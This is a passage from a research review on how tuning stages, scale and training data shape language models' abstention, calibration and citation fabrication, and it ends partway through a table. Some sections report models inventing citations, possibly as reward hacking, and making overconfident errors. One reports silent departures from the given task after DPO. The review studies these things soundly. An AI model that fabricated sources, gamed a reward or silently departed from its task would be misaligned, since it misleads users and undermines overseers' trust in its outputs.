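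Such drift would distort the comparison between stages if it affected some stages more than others, but a test found no sign of this (p = 0.83). Naboulsi also had 500 citations judged again and detected no difference between prompts, though with only about 62 citations per prompt in each period, this check could have missed a moderate difference.

The author alone made all the hand labels. In a sample of 150 citations, the system flagged 78% of those the author considered fabricated, and the author agreed with 78% of its flags. Of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed, only 12 were correct, so Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 more. Without that correction, the final rate for obscure works would be 49.8% instead of 56.7%.

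False alarms probably also inflate the rise. A response counts as fabricated if even one of its citations does. If the judge wrongly rejected 10% of real citations, a response with one real citation would be wrongly counted as fabricated 10% of the time, and a response with two, 19% of the time. Tuned models cite far more, so even if the judge were equally accurate on every citation, it would produce more false alarms per response for those models. This could hardly account for a 50-point rise, but it makes the exact size of the rise uncertain.

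### Why the reward remains a suspect

The study examines whether fabrication is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. A grader who likes well-sourced answers but does not check the sources would reward invented sources. Naboulsi tested whether such a grader is plausible by training a simple preference model on surface features of citations. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's responses above the base model's 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so the higher scores came almost entirely from having more citations.

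This shows that a careless reward could favour fabrication, but Naboulsi does not conclude that such a reward caused the fabrication, because the study never changes the reward. The pattern expected from reward hacking also did not appear, and instruction-following alone could explain even the results of the prompt experiment.

The models' rate of inventing sources rose mostly before preference tuning, which further weakens the case that preference tuning taught them to do it. A reward could still have had an indirect effect if preference-tuned models wrote some of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Testing this would require comparing otherwise identical runs with and without those examples.

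### Confidence and abstention after each stage

Confidence keeps rising through the later stages. Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 95%. These were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models. In the Tülu 3 8B lineage, the rate was 0.28% for the base model, 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, about 2.8% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest relative increase, and DPO the largest in percentage points.

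Huang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between base and tuned models to the weights, because it persisted when they gave both the same plain prompts. The counts support this less well than Huang and colleagues suggest. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a tuned model with its chat template and 108 as a tuned model with the plain prompt. With the plain prompt, the tuned model still made six times as many confident errors as the base model, but this increase was only 15% of the increase with the chat template. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, the shares were 34% and 51%. Differences in prompt format are less of a problem for comparisons between Tülu stages after the first step, because every checkpoint can then use the same template.

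Moon compared the stages of four recipes, including OLMo 3 7B, on multiple-choice questions. From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in all four, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the growth came from a uniform sharpening of the models' scores. When Moon rescaled each model's scores by a single number, calibration was about as good after preference tuning as before it. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

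If models abstained whenever this kind of confidence fell below a fixed level, preference tuning should have reduced abstention. On 1,000 short factual questions, with an instruction to abstain below a 75% chance of being right, Moon found otherwise:

| | Supervised | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% |
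| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% |

In OLMo 3, abstention rose by 22 points at the same stage that increased overconfidence. In Tülu 3, abstention barely changed at that stage, so a stage's name does not reliably predict its effect. Moon calls the stage comparisons observational and notes that the preference data effectively come from only two lineages. Some checkpoints also isolate the effect of a stage less cleanly than others, because SmolLM3's developers averaged several checkpoints to make its preference-tuned model and merged models to make the final one.

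Comparisons that need fluent output start after supervised fine-tuning. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) left out the OLMo 3 7B base model because its stories were incoherent. Of the three later checkpoints, the one saved after supervised fine-tuning wrote the most varied stories. Without the base model, the comparison can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already reduced variety.

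DPO's effect also depends on the behaviour tested. It made Tülu 3 70B better at declining unanswerable questions, but *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that on safety-related items, the share of responses faithful to the given task fell from 90.9% to 36.3% at the same stage, while silent departures from the task rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A general claim that DPO makes models more candid, or less candid, would be wrong for one of these tests.

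### A partial clash over tuning and abstention

Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* study found that tuned models avoided fewer questions than their base models. In *AbstentionBench*, however, Meta's tuning and the full Tülu 3 recipe both raised abstention. Larger models in the *Nature* study also tended to avoid fewer questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models showed no clear trend with size. Both studies could be right because they measured different things.

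Good tuning would lower abstention on the questions in the *Nature* study, which have answers. It would also raise recall in *AbstentionBench*, which counts only questions that a model should not answer directly.

The scoring differs as well. The *Nature* study counts rambling as avoidance. *AbstentionBench* does not count it as abstention, but it does count correcting a false premise, adding a caveat about outdated knowledge or setting out several points of view. Chatbots learn to write such replies, which base models seldom produce.

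Suppose a base model declines 100 of 1,000 answerable questions and rambles on 350, while its tuned version declines 50 and rambles on 10. On 1,000 unanswerable questions, the base model objects to 300 and the tuned version to 500. Avoidance as the *Nature* study defines it falls from 45% to 6%, while recall rises from 30% to 50%.

Part of the conflict may also come from a real change in how developers tune models, since Meta trained Llama 3 to decline some questions and the older BLOOMZ recipe was not designed for that.

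Results for Tülu 3 8B suggest that how often a model abstains depends heavily on the questions. Its final checkpoint abstained on 51% of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. Moon found that it abstained on only 2% of 500 ordinary factual questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. It lacked correct answers to many of these, since no checkpoint in that study got more than 61% right when required to answer every question. Tülu 3 can therefore often detect a faulty question, but it rarely abstains on a sound question that it can't answer correctly.

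The successor model in the running example stopped admitting ignorance on valid questions, so the rise in recall across Tülu 3's stages provides little evidence about that change. Running the *Nature* study's prompts on the four Tülu 3 checkpoints, and counting non-conforming output separately, would show at which stage of this recipe such a change occurs.

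## Statistical models fitted across many public models

Checkpoints from successive tuning stages exist for only a handful of recipes. To find out what holds more widely, a researcher can collect dozens or thousands of public models, record how their developers trained them, and fit one statistical model to them all. This requires no new training and covers far more variation in size and data than any single family. But developers did not assign sizes or data at random, and pooling brings back the differences between families that paired comparisons remove. The main studies of this kind predict benchmark scores rather than abstention, though the same methods and problems would apply to abstention.

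### Predicting scores from compute and capability

An ordinary *scaling law* relates a model's error to the computation its developer spent on training. Researchers have to fit it separately to each family, because families turn compute into performance at different rates, and most have only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pool families by putting a few general capabilities between compute and performance. For model m in family f:

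S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

log-odds(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

C_m is the training compute, S_m is a short list of capability scores, B_im is the result on standard benchmark i, and E_m is the error rate on some harder task. Only θ_f and ν_f differ between families. If one family gains two units of capability from ten times the compute and another gains one, the second needs a hundred times the compute to gain two. The last equation predicts the same error rate for any two models with the same capability scores, whatever their families.

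Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks along which models differ most. In 77 base models from 21 families, three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. Within families, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, although a straight line often fits well when there are only three to five points.

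Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how 30 stronger models would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. These predictions were much more accurate than ones made from compute alone. In May 2024 they also registered predictions for future models, and these held up on later releases, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The equations can predict well without identifying a cause, because capability is itself a result of training. They use a finished model's benchmark scores to predict its score on another evaluation, but they don't predict how the model would have behaved with more parameters or different training text. The terms θ_f and ν_f combine everything distinctive about a family, and compute combines parameters with tokens. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, look unusually efficient. Ruan and colleagues think this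 is probably because other models generated some of Phi's training text, and the compute figures exclude what those models used to generate it.

Capability would probably predict abstention less well than it predicts accuracy. For example, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate in the AA-Omniscience test but differed widely in how often they guessed. If their other benchmark scores were also alike, the equations would predict the same guessing rate for both. The difference in guessing might come from tuning or from anything else the two companies did differently.

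Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the best scores that developers can expect at a given level of pretraining compute. They use about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and 2,400 new ones, mostly for models with some post-training. For each benchmark they fit the 98th percentile of scores as an S-shaped curve:

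q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the base-ten logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four release periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next. A stable curve should have 98% of the newer models below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. That margin is loose, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models as expected scored above the curve. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On MATH, newer models kept exceeding the old curve,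 including models released up to March 2026.

A second model, fitted to parameter count and release date, shows how much scores can change at a fixed size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Parameter count cannot explain either rise, but longer pretraining, better training text and better tuning all could. The model cannot separate these causes because release date is a proxy for all three.

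Zhang and colleagues also find that base models score close to the post-trained curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval. This suggests that tuning improves MATH and IFEval scores more, although the curve is based on the best of many tuned versions, whereas each base model has only one score.

Although abstention has no best score, the gap between its 2nd and 98th percentiles at a given level of pretraining compute would show how widely models trained with the same compute differ. If that gap were large compared with the change from small to large models, it would be hard to defend an explanation based on compute alone.

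### Estimating the effect of training data

Other studies include design choices in the regression. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The study recorded architectural details and the shares of pretraining text that came from the web, books, code and other sources. It trained a large set of decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from parameter and token counts alone and then with the other features added.

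The extra features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by a relative 3% to 28%. The largest reduction was on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the error fell from 9.5 points to 6.9. The share of code in the training data mattered on many benchmarks. More code was associated with better programming scores, but a share above about 20% to 25% was associated with worse scores on language tasks.

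The result closest to abstention is that models that produced more web-like text scored lower on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Many developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so Liu and colleagues had each model write thousands of texts from only a start marker and classified them. For models whose data was known, the web-like share of their writing had a correlation of 0.92 with the web share of their pretraining text. But a model's writing also reflects other things, and recent models trained on synthetic text, which write less like the web, differ from older models in many other ways.

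TruthfulQA scores also varied little. Predicting the median for every model gave an average error of only 3.7 points, and the extra features lowered the error from 2.75 to 2.29. As a check, Liu and colleagues trained small models on data with different shares of web text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell with more web text, as they expected, but a finer measure based on the model's loss was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%. The web share may well affect truthfulness, but these results are weak evidence for it.

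Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, ran into a difficulty that bears directly on scale. They started from the standard formula for loss,

L = L∞ + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and L∞ is the loss that no amount of either would remove. In their 52 public models, those with more parameters also tended to have more tokens, so raising α and lowering β fits the data about equally well. The regression therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement to credit to parameters and how much to tokens. The mixture of text was nearly unrelated to parameter count, which makes its effects easier to estimate. Hamidieh and colleagues still call them associations.

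They tested these associations by training new models, with 30 and 150 million parameters, on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst for three benchmarks. The best mixture beat the worst in all six comparisons. But an even mixture beat the supposed best on instruction-following at the smaller size and lost to the supposed worst on mathematics at the larger. The formula was right about the broad direction but unreliable for finer choices. Thirty of the 52 public models came from a project that had deliberately varied its data, so this success is weaker evidence about ordinary releases.

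An alternative to regression is to compare matched models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared models that differed in only one of pretraining data, tokenizer and architecture. They trained many of the models themselves and took others from Hugging Face, for more than 6,000 checkpoints in total. For each group they plotted the loss on benchmark answers against the loss on ordinary text. The whole curve moved when the data changed, but it moved little with a different tokenizer or architecture. In their own runs, the number of parameters hardly affected it.

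Three of their models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, illustrate this:

| Architecture and data | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, C4 (general web text) | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu (educational web text) | 3.63 | 3.88 |

Two thirds of the gap between the two Mamba models comes from one benchmark, MMLU. The loss on MMLU was erratic, differing by more than a point between two Mamba models of nearly equal size, both trained on FineWeb-Edu. Without MMLU the gap shrinks from 0.87 to 0.36, but the data still matters far more than the architecture.

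Size still affects performance, because a larger model usually reaches a lower loss on ordinary text, which moves it along the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that size does not move the curve itself. An equivalent plot for abstention would show whether small and large base models that predict text equally well also decline to answer equally often. It would leave out any effect of size that comes from better prediction, which may be most of size's effect on abstention.

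### A causal model of leaderboard scores

Jin and colleagues go further and draw causal arrows between capabilities. They treat the base model as a common cause of everything its descendants can do, and each fine-tuning as an intervention on some of those capabilities. If a base model is good at both mathematics and following instructions, its descendants will tend to be good at both, even if neither skill helps the other. They therefore analyse the descendants of each base separately and look for a structure that the bases share:

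x = G·z

z_i = Σ w_ij · z_j + e_i, summing over the factors j that come before i

Here x is a model's scores on six benchmarks and z is its level on three hidden factors. G turns factors into scores and is the same for every base model, but the weights w can differ between base models. The terms e_i stand for independent influences on each factor, such as a particular choice of tuning data.

For each base, Jin and colleagues use independent component analysis to find combinations of scores that vary independently among the descendants. They then search for the G and the ordering of factors that best fit all the bases. The first factor tracks a broad reasoning benchmark, the second tracks IFEval, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. They interpret this as general problem-solving ability affecting instruction-following, and both affecting advanced mathematics. In the descendants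 of Llama 3 8B, for example, the second factor equals 2.76 times the first plus an independent term with a standard deviation of 24.

The structure holds for only four base models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B. Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common base models, set aside three whose scores varied in different patterns, and dropped Qwen2 7B because the fit was better without it. The remaining four therefore agree partly because of how they were chosen.

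Interpreting this fit causally requires several assumptions. The scores must depend linearly on the factors, with the same formula for every base model, and the independent influences must not be normally distributed. Nothing except the base model may directly affect two factors. This last assumption is doubtful on a public leaderboard, since a skilled team may use both better instruction data and better mathematics data. Jin and colleagues allow a little dependence and measure it at 0.04, where zero would be an exact fit. This supports the structure as a description, but a hidden cause such as the team's skill could produce similar scores without causal links between the factors.

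They also ran an experiment, fine-tuning four base models on IFEval itself. If instruction-following affects mathematics, the MATH scores should rise too:

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues count this as evidence that instruction-following affects mathematical performance. The gains in mathematics are small in the Qwen models and absent in the other two. Instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard gained much more, up to 26 points, but their developers changed far more than instruction-following.

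One of their regressions is meant to separate scale from tuning. It predicts the score on the broad reasoning benchmark from an S-shaped curve in pretraining compute, plus a constant for fine-tuned models. The constant is −1.7 points, which suggests that tuning has little effect, but it averages over thousands of recipes. The regression also assumes that tuning has the same effect at every scale, which the crossed comparisons of size and tuning give good reason to doubt.

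### Release dates, undisclosed data and unpublished models

Adding more models makes a regression more precise but does not remove confounding. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) singles out calendar time as a confounder. Newer model families have newer architectures, and their training text tends to resemble benchmark tasks more closely. If a regression includes only architecture, its estimate of architecture's effect will therefore include the effect of the training text.

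Release dates are public, so an analyst can add them to the regression. The cost is precision. If log size and release date have a correlation of r, including both multiplies the standard error of the size effect by

1 / √(1 − r²)

which is 2.3 when r is 0.9. In the extreme case where every newer model is also larger by the same factor, the two effects cannot be separated at all. Small recent models help most here, because they break the link between size and date.

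Training data is harder to adjust for because much of it is secret. For abstention, the most important missing data is probably the fine-tuning data. If developers give larger models more examples of hedging and refusal, a regression that omits them will attribute part of their effect to size.

The data also include only models that somebody has published. If small models score 40 on average and large ones 50, but developers release only the better small models, which average 46, the published gap is 4 points instead of 10. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies privately test many variants on a leaderboard and publish only the best result, which makes those companies' methods look better than they are.

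Liu and colleagues corrected for one kind of publication bias, in which noisy estimates look large and so attract attention, and found that the effects of architectural choices stayed small. They acknowledge that the correction cannot account for models that nobody trained or reported.

Pooling also averages over effects that may differ. *AI Cartography* (2026) fitted leaderboard data with a model that let the effect of size vary between contexts. The square of the average effect was only 1.12 times the variance of the effects. If the effects were normally distributed, about one in seven would have the opposite sign to the average. A general ability factor rose with size much more consistently. Similarly, the average effect of size on abstention could be clearly negative even though abstention rises with size in some families.

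### Three hundred models with one ancestor

The leaderboard that Jin and colleagues used has 332 descendants of Qwen2.5 14B. Fine-tuning normally leaves the parameter count and the pretraining unchanged, so comparing these models with each other provides almost no evidence about the effect of size or pretraining. Adding a fixed effect for each base model would remove these descendants from the estimate of the effect of size.

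Without fixed effects, having many descendants of each base can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose 300 descendants of a 7B base abstain on 20% of questions on average and 300 descendants of a 70B base abstain on 14%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. If all 600 models were independent, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be 0.8 points, and the effect of size would look certain.

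But two bases of the same size would also differ, because of their data and much else. Let the standard deviation of those differences be 5 points. For a base with n descendants, the variance of the average is then

5² + 10²/n

With 300 descendants per base, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points, which is larger than the gap. With 10 per base it would be 8.4, so the other 580 models reduce it by only 1.3 points. No number of descendants could bring it below 7.07, because there are only two bases.

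The same figures give an effective sample size. Differences between bases make up 25/125, or 20%, of the total variance, so 300 descendants are worth

300 / (1 + 299 × 0.20) ≈ 4.9

independent models for estimating the average at that size. Testing one or two descendants of each of 20 more bases would tell a researcher far more about scale than another thousand versions of Qwen2.5 14B.

Linguists have a similar problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a hierarchical model, which gives each language one component shared by its family and another of its own. In one of the paper's examples, the correlation between two features at the level of individual languages was 0.50, but the 95% interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98. A hierarchical model of abstention could have levels for the developer, the base model and the tuned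 version. It would still miss links between families, such as when two developers train on outputs from the same chatbot.

Shared ancestry among public models can also inflate a statistical model's measured accuracy. Hamidieh and colleagues tested theirs by holding out a fifth of the public models at a time. If the split ignores families, a held-out model may have close relatives among those used for fitting, which makes its score easier to predict than that of a model from a new family. Holding out whole families would be a fairer test.

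### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst cannot adjust for tuning data that nobody has disclosed, but can calculate how much it would have to matter to overturn a result. This is *sensitivity analysis*. A widely used version by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) reviews, describes a hidden confounder by two numbers. One is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that it explains, R²_D, after the regression has accounted for the measured factors. The other is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome, R²_Y, after accounting for the treatment as well. The largest bias that such a confounder could cause is

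bias = SE × √df × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. The formula gives the size of the bias but not its direction, as *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) points out.

Take a regression on the average abstention rates of 40 base models' descendants. Ten times as many parameters goes with 6 points less abstention, with a standard error of 2 and 36 degrees of freedom. Perhaps developers with larger models also collect more preference data, and its quantity explains 20% of the remaining variation in size and 40% of that in abstention. The bias could then be

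2 × 6 × √(0.40 × 0.20 / 0.80) = 3.8 points

and the true effect could be as small as −2.2 points or as large as −9.8.

The *robustness value* condenses this into one number, the share that a confounder would have to explain of both size and abstention to reduce the estimate to zero. It is the value of s that solves

s² / (1 − s) = t² / df

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. Here t is 3 in absolute terms, the right-hand side is 0.25 and s is 39%. A confounder more closely tied to size could be less closely tied to abstention and still do the same damage. Even one that explained all the remaining variation in abstention would need to explain at least 20% of that in size.

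Whether 39% is a lot depends on what else affects both size and abstention. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes a way to judge this for a related problem by treating a measured factor as if it were hidden and seeing how much it explains. Release date is a natural choice here. If it explains 50% of the remaining variation in size and 30% of that in abstention, a hidden factor of equal strength could cause a bias of 6.6 points, enough to cancel the whole estimate. The analyst would then have to argue that undisclosed tuning data matters less than release date, which would be difficult for abstention.

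The calculation should use base models as its units, because all the descendants of a base have the same size. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) develops the method for treatments that whole groups receive together, using group averages as the outcome. Treating individual models as the units instead can make a weak result look secure when there are many of them. With 3,000 models treated as independent and a t of 6, the p-value is about two in a billion, but the robustness value is only 10%.

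## Further training and other interventions on public models

Outsiders cannot adjust a regression for tuning data that a company keeps secret, but they can further train models with public weights on data they choose. This takes far less compute than pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fine-tuned 56 base models of up to 70 billion parameters using about 10,000 GPU-hours.

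### Equal task training before a comparison

Newer base models seem to get more out of the same pretraining compute than older ones. To measure the difference, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation for each benchmark:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the level of log C at which models begin to beat guessing, N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, and θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

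Better text or architecture could explain the newer models' advantage, but so could training on material that resembles the tests. By late 2023 some developers were reporting that they put instruction data into pretraining or chose their training text by its effect on benchmark scores. Outsiders could not tell how much of this training each model had received, so the researchers trained every model on the same large set of test-like examples before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

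They also created the gap artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and further training of both groups removed the lead. Changing the MMLU question format, so that the test compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of asking for a letter, reduced the newer models' advantage to less than 1 point, which suggests that much of what looked like extra knowledge was skill at multiple choice.

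The same treatment also shrank a second gap that an observational study could easily have misread. Models pretrained on English and Chinese initially led those pretrained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but after equal training the lead was small and not significant.

This reasoning assumes that the extra training continues until more practice would not help any of the models. Otherwise a model that starts ahead keeps part of its lead. The GSM8K result is also fairly imprecise. In a second regression with a more flexible curve for compute, the remaining advantage was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true advantage of 6 points would be compatible with the data. On two harder benchmarks, the gap shrank but stayed significant, from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The practice questions may not have been similar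 enough to these tests, or the newer models may really be better at the tests.

Giving models the same training also changes what appears to depend on scale. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models do no better than chance and larger ones improve sharply. Among the older models, the small ones did poorly on MMLU more because they lacked practice with the format than because they had too few parameters. Before the models practised, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly that of Pythia 410M. The practice also increased the variation in accuracy explained by a straight line in log compute from 63% to 95%.

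Suitable practice data is hard to find for many benchmarks, and the choice matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They instead propose reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first trains on a single example with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards its most common answer without using the correct one.

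Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average, according to their developers' figures. When Wang and Heckel trained all the models, including the base model, in the same way, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek's distilled model kept an advantage. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. But this kind of reinforcement learning may itself improve reasoning, in which case the base model caught up by a different route. The method would also prepare models poorly for a test of abstention because it rewards a model's most common answer. If a model usually guesses when it does not know, this would probably make it guess more consistently.

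For abstention, a few worked examples in the prompt provide a light form of equal preparation. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct five examples, one of which showed the right response to an unanswerable question:

| Size | Unanswerable questions declined, without and with examples | Answerable questions declined, without and with examples |
|---|---|---|
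| 3B | 9.4% → 59.2% | 18.8% → 23.2% |
| 7B | 47.2% → 45.9% | 12.7% → 12.5% |
| 32B | 56.9% → 66.2% | 11.5% → 15.0% |

Without the examples, the 32B model declined 47.5 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the 3B model. Adding the examples reduced the gap to 7 points, and the 7B model then declined fewer than the 3B. The examples led the 3B model to decline far more of the unanswerable questions but only slightly more of the answerable ones, so it was not just copying a pattern. It could already recognise many of the unanswerable questions, so most of the apparent effect of size here was on whether the model used that ability without being shown examples.

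### Swapped tuning datasets

Equal training removes differences in tuning, but a researcher can study their effects by tuning two base models on each of two datasets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to trace the origin of cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher number after seeing an irrelevant high one. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both Tülu 2 and Flan, the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

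The two original tuned models differed, for example, on a test of whether a model judges logical arguments by how believable their conclusions are. On valid arguments, tuning had moved OLMo's bias score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the datasets had caused these shifts, swapping them should have swapped the signs, but scores stayed negative for most models built on OLMo and positive for most built on T5.

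To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and grouped the points in different ways. The *silhouette score* runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models lie much closer to their own group than to the other:

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
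| Base model | 0.104 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Tuning data | 0.028 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Bias varied more with the base model than with the fine-tuning data, but the separation scores are all close to zero, so the groups overlap heavily. The effect of the data was visible mainly among the OLMo models. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, and the three-seed averages had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.59 with the original tuned models' bias scores.

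The paper reports that the grouping by base model is statistically significant, based on a test that shuffles the labels of individual models. But models that differ only in random seed are not independent evidence about base models. The four combinations of base model and fine-tuning data can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the split by base would come out best a third of the time by chance. A second comparison, of Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, gave the same result, which strengthens the case somewhat. The bias followed the base model, but this doesn't single out pretraining, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

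Itzhak and colleagues saved computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This could have weakened the effect of the fine-tuning data, but a much larger study suggests that using LoRA didn't matter much. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and 10 datasets, some with LoRA and some by updating all the weights. They then mapped 757 models, placing models close together if they gave similar probabilities to 1,950 test items. Models trained with LoRA ended up in nearly the same places as those trained by updating all the weights. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset.

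Models from one base share a tokenizer and nearly all of their training, so some of that clustering is expected. The changes in benchmark scores are more informative about tuning. They were broadly similar across base models, and five underlying patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation. General instruction data such as Alpaca usually raised scores, while Flan usually lowered them. A tuned model's overall position therefore depends mostly on its base, although the tuning data has a good deal of influence on the direction in which it moves.

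However, two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another, and a dataset generally helped more if the base model already predicted its text well. The same examples can therefore affect one base model more than another. Most of these runs used only 1,000 examples, and all the base models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the relative influence of base model and data might change with heavier tuning or larger models.

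### Tuning checkpoints from the middle of pretraining

Switching base models changes the architecture, pretraining text and length of pretraining all at once. When a developer has released intermediate checkpoints, researchers can vary only the length of pretraining. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining and tested each one before and after fine-tuning.

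Some abilities improved during pretraining and gained little from fine-tuning, while others showed no progress until fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base checkpoints' scores stayed flat throughout pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, so pretraining had improved the model in a way that the base checkpoints' scores did not show.

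A flat abstention rate across base checkpoints would therefore not rule out an effect of pretraining. Later checkpoints might learn much more than earlier ones from the same tuning examples about which questions to decline. Sun and Dredze ran each tuning once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model trained on less text, because its learning rate has usually not yet fallen to its final level.

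### Rewards for abstaining

None of these studies manipulated abstention. Reinforcement learning makes that easy because the researcher sets the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that maximises this score never abstains. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this kind of argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Liang and colleagues summarise as saying that rewards that favour guessing over abstaining leave models miscalibrated. The argument concerns incentives, so experiments are needed to show whether actual training suppresses abstention, and by how much.

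Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples that included abstentions, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing, and any other response earned 0. They then varied parts of the method:

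| Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
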